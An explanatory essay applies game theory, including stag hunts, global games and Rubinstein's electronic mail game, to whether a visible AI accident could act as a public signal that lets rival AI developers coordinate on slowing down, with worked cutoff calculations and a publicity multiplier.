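# Global games and AI accidents as public signals for mutual restraint

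## When rivals would restrain themselves if others did

A company developing advanced AI risks falling behind its competitors if it slows down for safety. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers one explanation for why companies keep competing even when they dislike it. Each may be willing to slow down if the others do, but none can count on the others to do so. A highly visible accident might change that, because every developer would see it and know that the others had seen it. Global games are models in which players act on noisy signals of an unknown state of the world that affects everyone's payoffs. They can be used to work out when an accident could lead to mutual restraint.

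At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading developers described roughly this position. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, in an exchange that the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints from Robert Wright's newsletter. In a joint session with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hassabis added that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. Amodei thought the technology might be built in one or two years and wished it would take "five to 10 years". He said he could not simply slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building it at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. According to the World Economic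 Forum's transcript, he added that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" the two could work it out.

Sources disagree about who said "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world" during the session. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* credits Amodei, while the Forum's machine-made transcript and a second one in the newsletter A Letter a Day credit Hassabis. The difference matters little because both men had already said much the same thing.

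### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Transformer described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations used the same term in September 2026, after the heads of rival American laboratories had called for a slowdown. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But in a prisoner's dilemma, such assurance would not lead either laboratory to slow down, because each does better by continuing to race even if the other stops.

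In that game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. A developer that was certain its rival would hold back would still race, and would profit more than if the rival raced too. The players can reach mutual restraint only if something changes the payoffs, such as an enforceable penalty.

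Martin describes something closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each goes for the stag if he trusts the other to join him, and otherwise settles for a hare. Both outcomes are equilibria. Hunting the stag is better for both players, but hunting hares is safer for a player unsure of the other. The hunters' choices are strategic complements, meaning that an action becomes more rewarding as more players take it. In a stag hunt, assurance that the other will cooperate can be enough to sustain cooperation without enforcement.

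One table can show both games. Each of two equal developers either races (pushes capabilities at full speed) or restrains itself (slows down). Payoffs are relative to mutual racing, which is set at 0, and each cell lists the developer's own payoff first.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | θ, θ | θ − 1, b |
| Developer races | b, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

The danger level θ is the value of restraint relative to mutual racing, so it rises with the shared danger. A developer that restrains itself alone still gets θ but loses 1 by being left behind, and all payoffs are measured in units of that loss. The temptation b is what a developer gains by racing while its rival restrains itself. When b is 0, this is the partnership game that Yildiz uses to introduce the subject in *Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, with "invest" in place of "restrain".

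A developer compares θ with b if its rival restrains itself, and θ − 1 with 0 if its rival races. If b lies between 0 and 1, these comparisons divide the values of θ into three ranges.

| Danger level | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ below b | Race | Race | Both race |
| θ between b and 1 | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race |
| θ above 1 | Restrain | Restrain | Both restrain |

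When θ is below 0, the developers prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so there is no dilemma. They face a prisoner's dilemma when θ is between 0 and b, and a coordination problem when it is between b and 1. Above 1, neither term applies, because a developer would slow down whatever its rival did.

Hassabis's answer does not settle which range the developers are in. Chang asked about a pause that everybody joined, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also say yes to that, because they too prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. It would be more telling to ask whether DeepMind would stay paused if its rivals had already stopped and could not quickly restart. The Davos answers are therefore some evidence that θ is above 0, but much weaker evidence that it is above b.

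Loose usage often comes from confusing "racing is an equilibrium" with "racing is the only equilibrium". *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an analysis of coordination failures that covers AI governance, distinguishes the two and derives universal acceleration as the unique equilibrium only under its stronger conditions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and disputes it.

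### Two things an accident can do

Suppose a developer thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint then brings θ − (1 − p) on average, and racing brings pb. Restraint pays when

p > (1 − θ) / (1 − b).

Suppose b is 0.4 and an accident raises the danger level from 0.3 to 0.6. Before the accident, the probability required by the formula is above 1, so restraint would not have been justified even for a developer certain that the other would show it. Afterwards, restraint is justified if a developer thinks the other's restraint is more than two-thirds likely. If each still puts that chance at one in ten, both keep racing, which is rational given their beliefs.

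Now suppose the danger level had been 0.6 all along and everyone knew it. An accident that revealed nothing new about the danger could still end the race if it raised each developer's estimate of the chance that the other would show restraint above two-thirds. Moving θ into the middle range and changing what rivals expect of each other within that range are therefore separate effects, and an accident can have either one without the other.

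The evidence people usually offer for mutual restraint is about θ. For example, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They collect open letters, expert statements and opinion polls to show that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which they think makes a moratorium more plausible. But in the "Trust" part of their model, where both outcomes are stable, they say the result depends on diplomatic trust and the signalling of intentions. A poll about extinction gives a government little information about what its rival will do.

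### Whether the three ranges are realistic

Other models of AI races show the same pattern. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. A safe player earns 59 against another safe player and 5.4 against an unsafe one. An unsafe player's payoff is the chance of escaping disaster multiplied by 121.6 against a safe player, or by 68 against another unsafe one. Unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the disaster risk is below 0.515. Between 0.515 and 0.921, safe play and unsafe play are both equilibria, and above 0.921 only safe play is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three regions in a race that unfolds over time.

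The upper range is the most doubtful of the three. In the game with the 0.921 threshold, disaster strikes only a player who was unsafe, so a player can avoid it by being careful. A runaway AI system, however, might harm everybody, whoever built it. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models that case. The winner of the race gains W and the loser loses W, but with probability q the winner loses control of its system and both sides suffer D. If the rival has stopped, racing brings an expected gain of (1 − q)W and an expected loss of qD. If D is nine times W, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once q passes 10%. If the rival is still racing, a developer faces the expected loss qD whether it races or not, so racing remains the best reply for any q below 100%.

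Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases its argument on this cancellation. Because a shared catastrophe enters both players' payoffs identically, its size does not deter them, and they deploy even when they expect to lose by it. The mathematics is sound for the case Tan considers, a race already under way in which the opponent accelerates by default. But that case covers only the right-hand column of the payoff table. In the left-hand column, where the rival restrains itself, a developer that races creates a danger that would otherwise not exist, so the size of the danger matters to its decision.

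If the danger is wholly shared, a lone restrainer gets −1 instead of θ − 1. The upper range disappears, and the middle range extends from b upwards without limit. No accident, however bad, would end the race through fear alone, because each developer's choice would still depend on what it expected its rival to do. A developer may still have private reasons to hold back, such as liability or damage to its own operations. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts goes further, writing in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". Whether such private reasons exist matters for the theory, since the standard argument in global games starts at danger levels so low or so high that a developer's choice does not depend on its rival, and works inwards.

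The table also assumes that the developers are equally capable. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wide capability gap can produce a case not covered above, in which the leader, confident of winning, pauses to reduce the risk, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. A public accident could make this worse if it slowed only the leader.

The argument also depends on the size of the temptation, b. If b exceeds 1, a lone racer gains more than a lone restrainer loses by being left behind, and the choices are no longer complements. For danger levels between 1 and b, each developer wants to do the opposite of the other, racing if its rival restrains and restraining if its rival races. This is the game of Chicken, which *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic tests for AI models, associates with brinkmanship. *GT-HarmBench* classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma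 and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In Chicken, evidence that a rival is being cautious gives a developer a reason to speed up, so the case for accidents as a route to mutual restraint no longer holds. Nobody appears to have measured b for AI developers. It would be higher if the winner took the whole prize and lower if latecomers got a share.

### Private warnings, public warnings and common knowledge

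Within the middle range, a developer has to predict its rival's choice, which depends on what the rival expects the developer to do. It therefore matters how each of them learned about the danger, as well as what they learned.

A private signal is evidence that only one developer sees, such as an alarming result in an internal test, while a public signal is evidence that all developers see and all know the others have seen. If two laboratories separately run the same test and get the same alarming result, both know that the danger is in the middle range. But the first does not know that the second knows, so it has no particular reason to expect restraint. If the first learned of the second's result through a confidential tip, it would still have to wonder whether the second knew about the first's result. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows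 it, and so on without end.

In theory, a few links in the chain may not be enough. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) describes the economist Ariel Rubinstein's result that players with "almost common knowledge", where the chain is very long but finite, can behave quite differently from players whose chain never ends. The classic setting is two armies that win only if they attack together and both suffer if one attacks alone. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) studies a family of such games in which players also choose when to attack, and characterises equilibrium behaviour through a form of common knowledge, whatever technology the players use to communicate.

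The idea already appears in AI policy research. In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that cooperation between two countries becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of acceleration outweigh the advantage of being first. The game is therefore not always a prisoner's dilemma, despite the title. They expect incentives to favour acceleration until coordination mechanisms rest on "a common knowledge of the global risks". Their model cannot show how that knowledge would arise, because both countries have the same information and perceptions from the start.

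### Where the idea comes from

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that when a game has several equilibria and the players cannot talk, they look for an outcome that stands out, which he called a focal point. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden later asked people to name a year or an English city and paid them for matching an unseen partner. Most chose the current year, 1990, when asked for a year and London when asked for a city. People who had nothing to match gave different answers. An accident could serve as a focal point for when to slow down, but less obviously for how much or for how long, which a table with two actions leaves out.

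Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) focused on publicity rather than salience. It argued that ceremonies, rallies and mass broadcasts help people coordinate because each person in the audience knows that the others are watching. One of Chwe's examples is television advertising. When people want a product partly because others have it, its maker favours the most popular programmes and pays more per viewer to advertise on them. On this view, a shared audience has value beyond the number of people in it.

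Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied this idea to AI in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay draws on an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone responded about 75% of the time, but only about 10% responded when they were with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm creates common knowledge of a fire, so nobody looks foolish for leaving, but does little to inform people that there is one. The essay's main claim is that there will be no such alarm for AI.

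The analogy fits developers imperfectly. Someone who leaves a burning building is safer whether or not the others follow, and only embarrassment holds that person back. In the table's terms, θ is above 1 for everyone in the room. A developer in the middle range has a stronger reason to wait, because stopping alone would leave it worse off than racing. An alarm for developers would have to make each of them believe that the others were about to stop, which takes more than making worry respectable.

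No published paper appears to model an AI accident as the public signal in a global game. The argument has to combine the economics of global games, the literature on common knowledge and recent models of AI races, and nobody has tested that combination. The nearest formal treatment, Tan's, concludes that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of an existential one, will fail to slow the race because the winner still takes everything. That conclusion follows if an accident changes neither the prize nor the rival's behaviour. Tan's model has no signals through which an accident could change what one developer expects of another, so it does not cover that possibility.

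## What happens when each developer has only its own warning

Suppose two developers run separate safety tests and keep the results to themselves. Each has an estimate of the danger and knows that its rival has one too, but not what it is. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993) analyzed how rational players act in this position in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In games with two players and two actions, they found that a small amount of private noise reduces two possible outcomes to one, which is not always the one both players prefer.

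Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2001), in *Global Games: Theory and Applications*, present a simple version of the result. Its payoffs match those of the earlier table with the temptation b set to 0, so racing always brings 0. Each developer sees

x = θ + noise,

where the noise follows a bell curve centred on zero and is independent for each developer. Before the tests, every danger level seems equally likely, so a developer's best estimate of θ is x itself. Restraint then brings x minus the chance that the rival races, and it pays when x is the larger of the two.

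### How the two ranges spread until they meet

A developer whose signal is below 0 races even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, and one whose signal is above 1 holds back even if it is certain that its rival will race. In both cases the developer's action is dominant, meaning that it is best whatever the rival does. The first step of the argument is to delete every plan in which a developer fails to take a dominant action.

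Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a developer sees a signal of 0.05. The difference between the two developers' signals has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so there is a 36% chance that the rival's signal is below 0, in which case the rival is sure to race. Restraint therefore yields at most 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.31, which is less than racing yields, so the developer races. The same reasoning rules out restraint for every signal up to about 0.15, where the chance of a rival signal below 0 has fallen to 15%.

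Both developers can work this out, so each knows that its rival races at any signal below 0.15. That makes restraint too risky at signals up to 0.25, and repeating the argument raises this limit further. The same reasoning extends restraint to signals below 1. If a developer's signal is 0.9, there is a 24% chance that its rival's signal is above 1, where the rival is sure to hold back. The chance that the rival races is therefore at most 76%, which is less than 0.9, so restraint is the better choice.

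| Round of deletion | Developer must race below | Developer must restrain above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The ranges keep spreading until they meet at 0.5. Suppose developers race below some signal κ that is less than 0.5. A developer whose signal is exactly κ thinks its rival's signal is as likely to be lower as higher, so the chance that the rival races is at least one half. That is more than κ, so this developer races too and the boundary moves up. The same argument in reverse moves the upper boundary down. A developer on the boundary is indifferent only at 0.5, so the cutoff κ, the expected danger level above which a developer restrains itself, is 0.5.

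This is a stronger result than finding an equilibrium, because reasoning that both developers can follow eliminates every other plan without assuming that they expect any particular outcome. Daisuke Oyama's lecture slides *Global Games I* (2023) call this process of elimination "contagion".

### Why more accurate tests do not remove the problem

If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the second round would move the lower boundary only to about 0.03. The spread would take more rounds, but it would still end at 0.5. At the cutoff, a developer's choice depends on whether its rival's reading is likely to be higher or lower than its own. A more accurate test gives the developer a better estimate of the danger but doesn't help it judge how the two readings compare.

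If there were no noise and θ were common knowledge, mutual racing and mutual restraint would both be equilibria for any θ between 0 and 1. The set of equilibria therefore changes abruptly between almost perfect private signals and common knowledge. The flat starting belief makes the arithmetic exact, but Morris and Shin show that other smooth starting beliefs lead to the same cutoff as the noise shrinks. This result requires the private signals to become much more precise than the information the developers share, and a public signal can violate that condition.

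Two developers can know a lot about θ and about each other's beliefs and still race. In one of Morris and Shin's examples, both see a signal of 0.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.006, Morris and Shin's formula implies that each developer is at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2. Each is also at least 99% sure that the other is that sure, and so on for ten levels. If it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium. But both developers race because their signals are below 0.5.

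The chain fails because the developers become less certain with each further step. In this example, the danger level they can be 99% confident of falls by about 0.02 per step. By the twenty-first step it is below 0, where a developer races whatever its rival does. Game theorists have a weaker standard than common knowledge, called common p-belief, which requires each step of the chain to hold with probability at least p. Morris and Shin show that private signals of this kind do not produce even common p-belief that θ exceeds any given level, for any p above one half.

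Carlsson and van Damme's companion paper, *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), makes the same argument using hunters who each estimate the number of hares in a forest. A hunter who sees very many hares abandons the stag. One who sees slightly fewer would otherwise stay, but suspects that another hunter has seen enough to leave. A third, who sees fewer still, worries that the second will leave. This doubt can spread to hunters who have seen far too few hares to have a good reason of their own to leave.

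### The uniform-belief shortcut

A developer does not have to go through these rounds to reach the right decision. Morris and Shin give a three-step procedure that produces the same behaviour:

1. Estimate θ from the signal.
2. Suppose that the share of other developers who restrain themselves is equally likely to be anything from none to all.
3. Choose the action that is best on that assumption.

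With one rival, the second step means treating restraint and racing as equally likely. This belief is correct at the cutoff but often inaccurate elsewhere. For example, a developer with an accurate test and a signal of 0.9 can be almost certain that its rival will hold back. Away from the cutoff, the belief still leads to the correct action, because restraint becomes more attractive as the danger rises.

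With more rivals, the belief comes from a developer not knowing its rank. If five developers run equally good tests, one that sees only its own result has no reason to think any rank, from most to least alarming, is more likely than another. The number of rivals with more alarming readings is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, argue that these beliefs about rank produce the result. On their account, the rational choice is unique whenever the players are close to common certainty about these beliefs, and noisy signals, the usual explanation, are one way to produce that certainty.

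In a symmetric game with two players, an action is risk-dominant if it is the best response to a rival who is equally likely to choose either action. Carlsson and van Damme originally proved that, in two-by-two games generally, players choose the risk-dominant outcome as the noise vanishes. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already proposed risk dominance for choosing between equilibria, but they ranked it below payoff dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is better for everyone. Under their theory, the developers would restrain themselves at any θ above 0. One defence of that view is that players who know they would agree on the better outcome if they could talk should be able to reach it without talking.

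Carlsson and van Damme reply with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Carlsson and van Damme think many people would hesitate, even after a chance to talk, although both players would gain if both accepted. The payoffs in the developers' game have the same proportions when the danger level is 0.1. A developer that holds back gains 0.1 if its rival does too and loses 0.9 if its rival doesn't, so it would have to be more than 90% sure that its rival will hold back. Competitors that have not even compared test results probably have little basis for such confidence.

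### What temptation and extra developers do to the cutoff

Morris and Shin's example leaves out the temptation b. Adding it is a new calculation rather than a published result, but the shortcut makes it brief. Against a fifty-fifty rival, restraint brings θ − 1/2 and racing brings b/2. Restraint is better when θ exceeds

κ = (1 + b) / 2.

If b is 0.6, the cutoff is 0.8. If the danger level were common knowledge, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium from 0.6 upwards. Between 0.6 and 0.8, then, developers race only because their warnings are private. For any b between 0 and 1, the range where restraint is lost this way is the lower half of the range in which racing and restraint are both equilibria under common knowledge.

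In the earlier example, b was 0.4 and an accident raised the danger level from 0.3 to 0.6, which was enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium. But the cutoff is 0.7, so if each developer had learned of the new danger only from its own tests, both would have kept racing, even though neither would have misjudged the danger or preferred that outcome.

More developers can make matters worse. Suppose b is 0 and restraint works only if all n developers take part. A developer that restrains itself gets θ if everyone else does, and θ − 1 otherwise. Under the shortcut, the chance that all the others hold back is 1/n, so the cutoff is

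κ = 1 − 1/n.

The cutoff is 0.5 for two developers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Carlsson and van Damme proved the underlying theorem for a stag hunt in which every hunter must help to catch the stag. Its application to AI developers here is new. If each of the five developers could also collect a temptation payoff of 0.6 by racing while all the others held back, the same method would give a cutoff of 0.92.

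The need for unanimity is the main reason restraint gets harder as the number of developers grows. In Morris and Shin's version with many players, the payoff from restraint rises steadily with the share of others who join, and the cutoff stays at 0.5 however many players there are. Intermediate cases are easy to calculate for five developers if b is 0 and restraint works once some minimum number take part.

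| Developers needed, out of five | Cutoff with private warnings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 |

Excusing one developer from the agreement lowers the cutoff by 0.2. This helps only if the excused developer cannot create the danger alone and gains little by racing while the others wait. The top row probably applies to a danger that any single developer could unleash.

### Why developers cannot simply compare results

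The developers could try to remedy this by telling each other what they have found. Following work by Sandeep Baliga and Morris, Morris and Shin discuss a version of the game in which players can exchange messages that nobody can verify and that don't directly affect payoffs. If each player benefits from the other's cooperation only when both cooperate, there is an equilibrium in which both report their signals honestly and cooperate whenever this is better for both.

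Honesty is harder to sustain if a player benefits from the other's cooperation regardless of its own choice. A developer that intends to race would then still want its rival to slow down, so it has a reason to exaggerate its alarm. In Morris and Shin's example, no equilibrium with fully truthful reports achieves the best outcome, although partly informative talk may still help. Rival AI companies are surely closer to this case. A developer that privately warned a competitor about a frightening test result would have to expect the competitor to question its motives.

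### Rubinstein's electronic mail game

Even honest messages may not be enough to secure mutual restraint. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Ariel Rubinstein, 1989) showed this with two players, only one of whom learns which situation they are in. The game can be recast for two developers, with probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. The technology is harmless with probability 0.51, in which case racing is best whatever the other developer does. It is dangerous with probability 0.49, and θ is then 0.4. Mutual restraint is then better than mutual racing, but restraint is the better choice for a developer only if it is at least 60% sure that its rival will hold back too.

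Only the first developer learns whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, the first developer's computer automatically sends a message to the second developer's computer. The second computer automatically confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so an exchange averages about a hundred messages. Each developer can see how many messages its own computer has sent.

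If the first developer's computer has sent nothing, the technology is harmless and that developer races. If the second developer has received nothing, it is about 99% sure the technology is harmless, so it races too.

Now suppose the first developer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message was lost or the reply was. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because a reply can go missing only if the message arrived. The first developer therefore thinks there is a 50.25% chance that its rival received nothing and will race. It cannot be 60% sure of restraint, so it races. The second developer faces the same problem if it has sent one reply and heard nothing more. Its reply is more likely to have been lost than the first developer's next message, and the first developer races if it doesn't receive that reply. The same reasoning applies after any number of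 messages. After fifty confirmations in each direction, both developers know that the technology is dangerous, and each knows that the other knows, but both still race.

This result depends on the 60% requirement. If θ were 0.7, a developer would need to be only 30% sure of its rival's restraint, so the first developer could safely act on a single unconfirmed message, and the second could act on receiving it. In both the electronic mail game and the game with noisy tests, when b is 0, mutual restraint is fragile below a danger level of 0.5, where it is not risk-dominant, and can survive above it.

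Real messages do not usually bounce back and forth automatically, but *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, finds that the result survives more realistic timing. It also holds for more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. A series of smaller meetings between laboratories could therefore run into the same problem, since each meeting can leave those present unsure what the absent ones will be told. When players choose whether to send messages, the paper says only that the result may survive.

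### What the result assumes

The developers' choices must be strategic complements, which in the two-player game means that b is below 1. David Frankel (2024) relaxes this condition for several theories of equilibrium selection. Roughly, the weaker condition requires only that an action worth taking at one level of participation is also worth taking at every higher level. Players then still act as if they were responding to some fictional distribution of others' actions. Chicken does not meet even this weaker condition.

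The argument also needs danger levels at which each action is dominant, because the deletion starts from them, though these levels can be very unlikely. The lower range is easy to justify, because a developer that thinks the danger is negligible will race. The upper range is more doubtful, because it disappears if the danger is wholly shared. With b at 0 and very small noise, the deletion then extends the range in which developers race from 0 up to a danger level of 1. Above 1, the deletion does not rule out racing, so both outcomes remain possible however alarming the private signals become.

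A private reason for stopping, such as liability, could restore the upper range even if it mattered only at extreme danger levels. Restraint would then spread down to 1. A developer that would stop regardless of its rivals could have the same effect. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) finds something similar in a game where people are unsure how many others might join. A small chance that some participants will always cooperate can lead everyone to cooperate when the expected group is large. A few committed developers could therefore matter more than their market share suggests, provided that the others believe in the commitment.

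Whether restraint can survive also depends on the kind of private uncertainty. In the games above, developers receive separate readings of the same danger. Carlsson and van Damme also consider hunters who each have an independent chance of meeting a hare. Cooperation can then survive, because one hunter's luck reveals nothing about another's. If each of five developers has a 5% chance of a private breakthrough that would make it race regardless, there is an 81% chance that none of a developer's four rivals has had one. Restraint can then be an equilibrium for developers without a breakthrough at any danger level above about 0.19, compared with a cutoff of 0.8 for noisy readings of a shared danger. Carlsson and van Damme say that the choice between the two models depends on context. The shared-danger model seems the better starting point for safety tests on similar AI systems, but the independent-chance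 model may better fit developers' finances and secret research.

Uniqueness also depends partly on players having only two actions. *Essays on Information Economics* (Rafael Veiel, 2025) shows that vanishing noise selects one equilibrium in almost all two-action games with strategic complements, but can fail to do so when players have more choices. A developer deciding how much to slow down, rather than whether to, might therefore still face several possible outcomes.

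Finally, the deletion argument assumes that the developers are rational, that each knows the other is, and that this chain continues far enough for the ranges to meet. It also assumes common knowledge of how accurate the tests are, which Morris and Shin admit is hard to defend literally. The assumption about rationality matters less in the game with noisy tests, because the shortcut gives developers a simple rule that produces the same choice. It matters more in Rubinstein's game, where someone who thinks only a few steps ahead might treat three confirmations as enough, and a rival who knew this would do well to hold back after about as many.

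## Why a public warning moves behaviour more than a private one

Two developers that know only their own test results, and face no temptation to race, hold back only if they expect a danger level above 0.5. An accident that both can see also gives them shared evidence. Morris and Shin model this by adding a public signal to the game with noisy tests. The public evidence puts the danger level θ around y, with a standard deviation of τ, and both developers know this. Each then runs its own test and sees a private signal x, whose noise has a standard deviation of σ. A smaller τ means more precise public evidence, and a smaller σ means more accurate tests. The temptation b stays at 0 for now.

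### The cutoff with public evidence

A developer combines the two kinds of evidence, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Its expected danger level is

m = (σ²y + τ²x) / (σ² + τ²).

Next, it has to guess what its rival has seen. The rival's test measures the same danger, so the developer's best guess of the rival's signal is also m. This guess has a standard deviation s, which reflects both the developer's remaining doubt about θ and the noise in the rival's test:

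s² = (2σ²τ² + σ⁴) / (σ² + τ²).

Suppose the rival restrains itself whenever its own expected danger level is above κ. From the formula for m, this means that its private signal must be above κ + (σ²/τ²)(κ − y). A developer that is itself exactly at the cutoff, with m = κ, therefore thinks the rival will race with probability

Φ((σ²/τ²)(κ − y) / s).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Restraint brings κ minus this probability, and racing brings 0. The developer is indifferent when κ equals the probability, which gives Morris and Shin's equation for the cutoff:

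κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where γ = (σ²/τ⁴)(σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²).

The number γ combines the terms in σ and τ. When the public evidence is vague, γ is close to 0, so the cutoff is close to 0.5, as it is with private signals alone. The value of γ grows as the public evidence becomes more precise. If γ exceeds 2π, or about 6.28, the equation has more than one solution for some values of y, so the game again has several equilibria.

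Public evidence affects the cutoff because it helps a developer guess how worried its rival is. If a developer expects a danger level below y, its own test must have been more reassuring than the public evidence, and its rival's test was probably less reassuring than its own. The rival is therefore probably the more worried of the two, which makes restraint safer and lowers the cutoff. By the same reasoning, restraint is riskier if y is below the cutoff.

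### The same estimate, opposite choices

This example shows how large the effect can be, using new calculations from Morris and Shin's equation. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI developers. Private tests have a standard deviation of 0.5. Before the accident, public evidence puts the danger at 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1, so γ is about 0.14 and the cutoff is about 0.535. A developer whose own test reads 0.4 expects a danger level of 0.38, which is below the cutoff, so it races.

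After a visible accident, the public estimate of the danger is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.4. This raises γ to about 7.02, which is just high enough for several solutions at some values of y, but there is only one when y is 0.6. The cutoff falls to about 0.087. The developer's own test result has not changed, but the developer now expects a danger level of about 0.52 and restrains itself.

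If the developer had learned of the accident through a source unknown to its rival, it would have kept racing. Its estimate would still have risen to 0.52, but the rival would have kept to its old plan, so the developer's cutoff would have stayed close to where it was, at about 0.538.

| | Before the accident | Only this developer learns of it | Both see it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected danger level | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
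| Cutoff | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.087 |
| Chance that the rival restrains | 38% | 45% | 98% |
| Expected gain from restraint | −0.24 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Better choice | Race | Race | Restrain |

The accident raises the developer's expected gain from restraint in two ways. From the first column to the second, the developer learns about the danger, and the expected gain rises by about 0.22. From the second to the third, it learns what its rival has learned but nothing more about the danger, and the expected gain rises by another 0.53. The chance that the rival restrains also rises in the first step, from 38% to 45%, because a greater danger makes it more likely that the rival's own test was alarming.

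Slightly worse private news would also make the developer in the middle column hold back, but the result does not depend on that developer being so close to switching. Any developer that expects a danger level between about 0.09 and 0.53 would race if its evidence were private and hold back after the public accident. If the true danger level is 0.6, the chance that both developers hold back is about 26% before the accident. It rises to 39% if both learn of the accident but each thinks the other has not, and to 99% if they see it publicly.

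Much of a public warning's effect comes from the precision of the evidence. A mere rumour of an accident, which moved y to 0.6 but left τ at 1, would have lowered the cutoff only to about 0.48. The developer would have expected a danger level of 0.44, below the cutoff, and would have kept racing even though its rival had heard the same rumour.

Leaving out the temptation also makes the accident look more effective than it might be. When b is above 0, the equation becomes

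κ = b + (1 − b)Φ(√γ(κ − y)).

If b is 0.4, as in the earlier examples, the same accident raises the cutoff from about 0.74 to about 0.85. With private signals alone, the cutoff would be 0.7. Precise public evidence that the danger is around 0.6 gives each developer good reason to think that the other is below the cutoff and will race. A public accident therefore has to be alarming enough to outweigh the temptation to race, and 0.6 is not enough here.

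### The publicity multiplier

The example changes both y and τ at once. To isolate the effect of y, raise it slightly and hold everything else constant. Write z for √γ(κ − y) and φ(z) for the height of the standard bell curve at z. Differentiating both sides of the cutoff equation, again with b at 0, gives

dκ/dy = √γφ(z)(dκ/dy − 1),

and therefore

dκ/dy = −√γφ(z) / (1 − √γφ(z)).

The slope is negative whenever √γφ(z) is below 1, as it is in both situations in the example. More alarming public evidence then both raises each developer's estimate of the danger and lowers the cutoff. The slope is about −0.17 before the accident and −0.72 after it, so the same small rise in y would lower the cutoff about four times as much after the accident as before.

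Morris and Shin measure the extra effect by asking how much more reassuring a private signal would have to be to cancel out a small rise in y. If only the developer's estimate of θ mattered, a rise of 0.1 would be cancelled by a fall of 0.1 × σ²/τ² in the private signal. Before the accident, that is 0.025. But the developer also has to allow for the effect on its rival, so it takes a fall of about 0.047 to leave it indifferent. The ratio of the two is the publicity multiplier,

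ζ = (1 + (τ²/σ²)√γφ(z)) / (1 − √γφ(z)),

which is about 1.9 before the accident and 2.2 after it.

The multiplier comes from a series of adjustments. When y rises by 0.1, the lowest private signal at which each developer restrains itself falls by 0.025. Each developer knows that the other is now more willing to hold back, so this threshold falls by a further 0.012. That makes both more willing still, which lowers the threshold by another 0.005, and so on until the total fall reaches 0.047. If only one developer received the same news, the series would stop after the first step.

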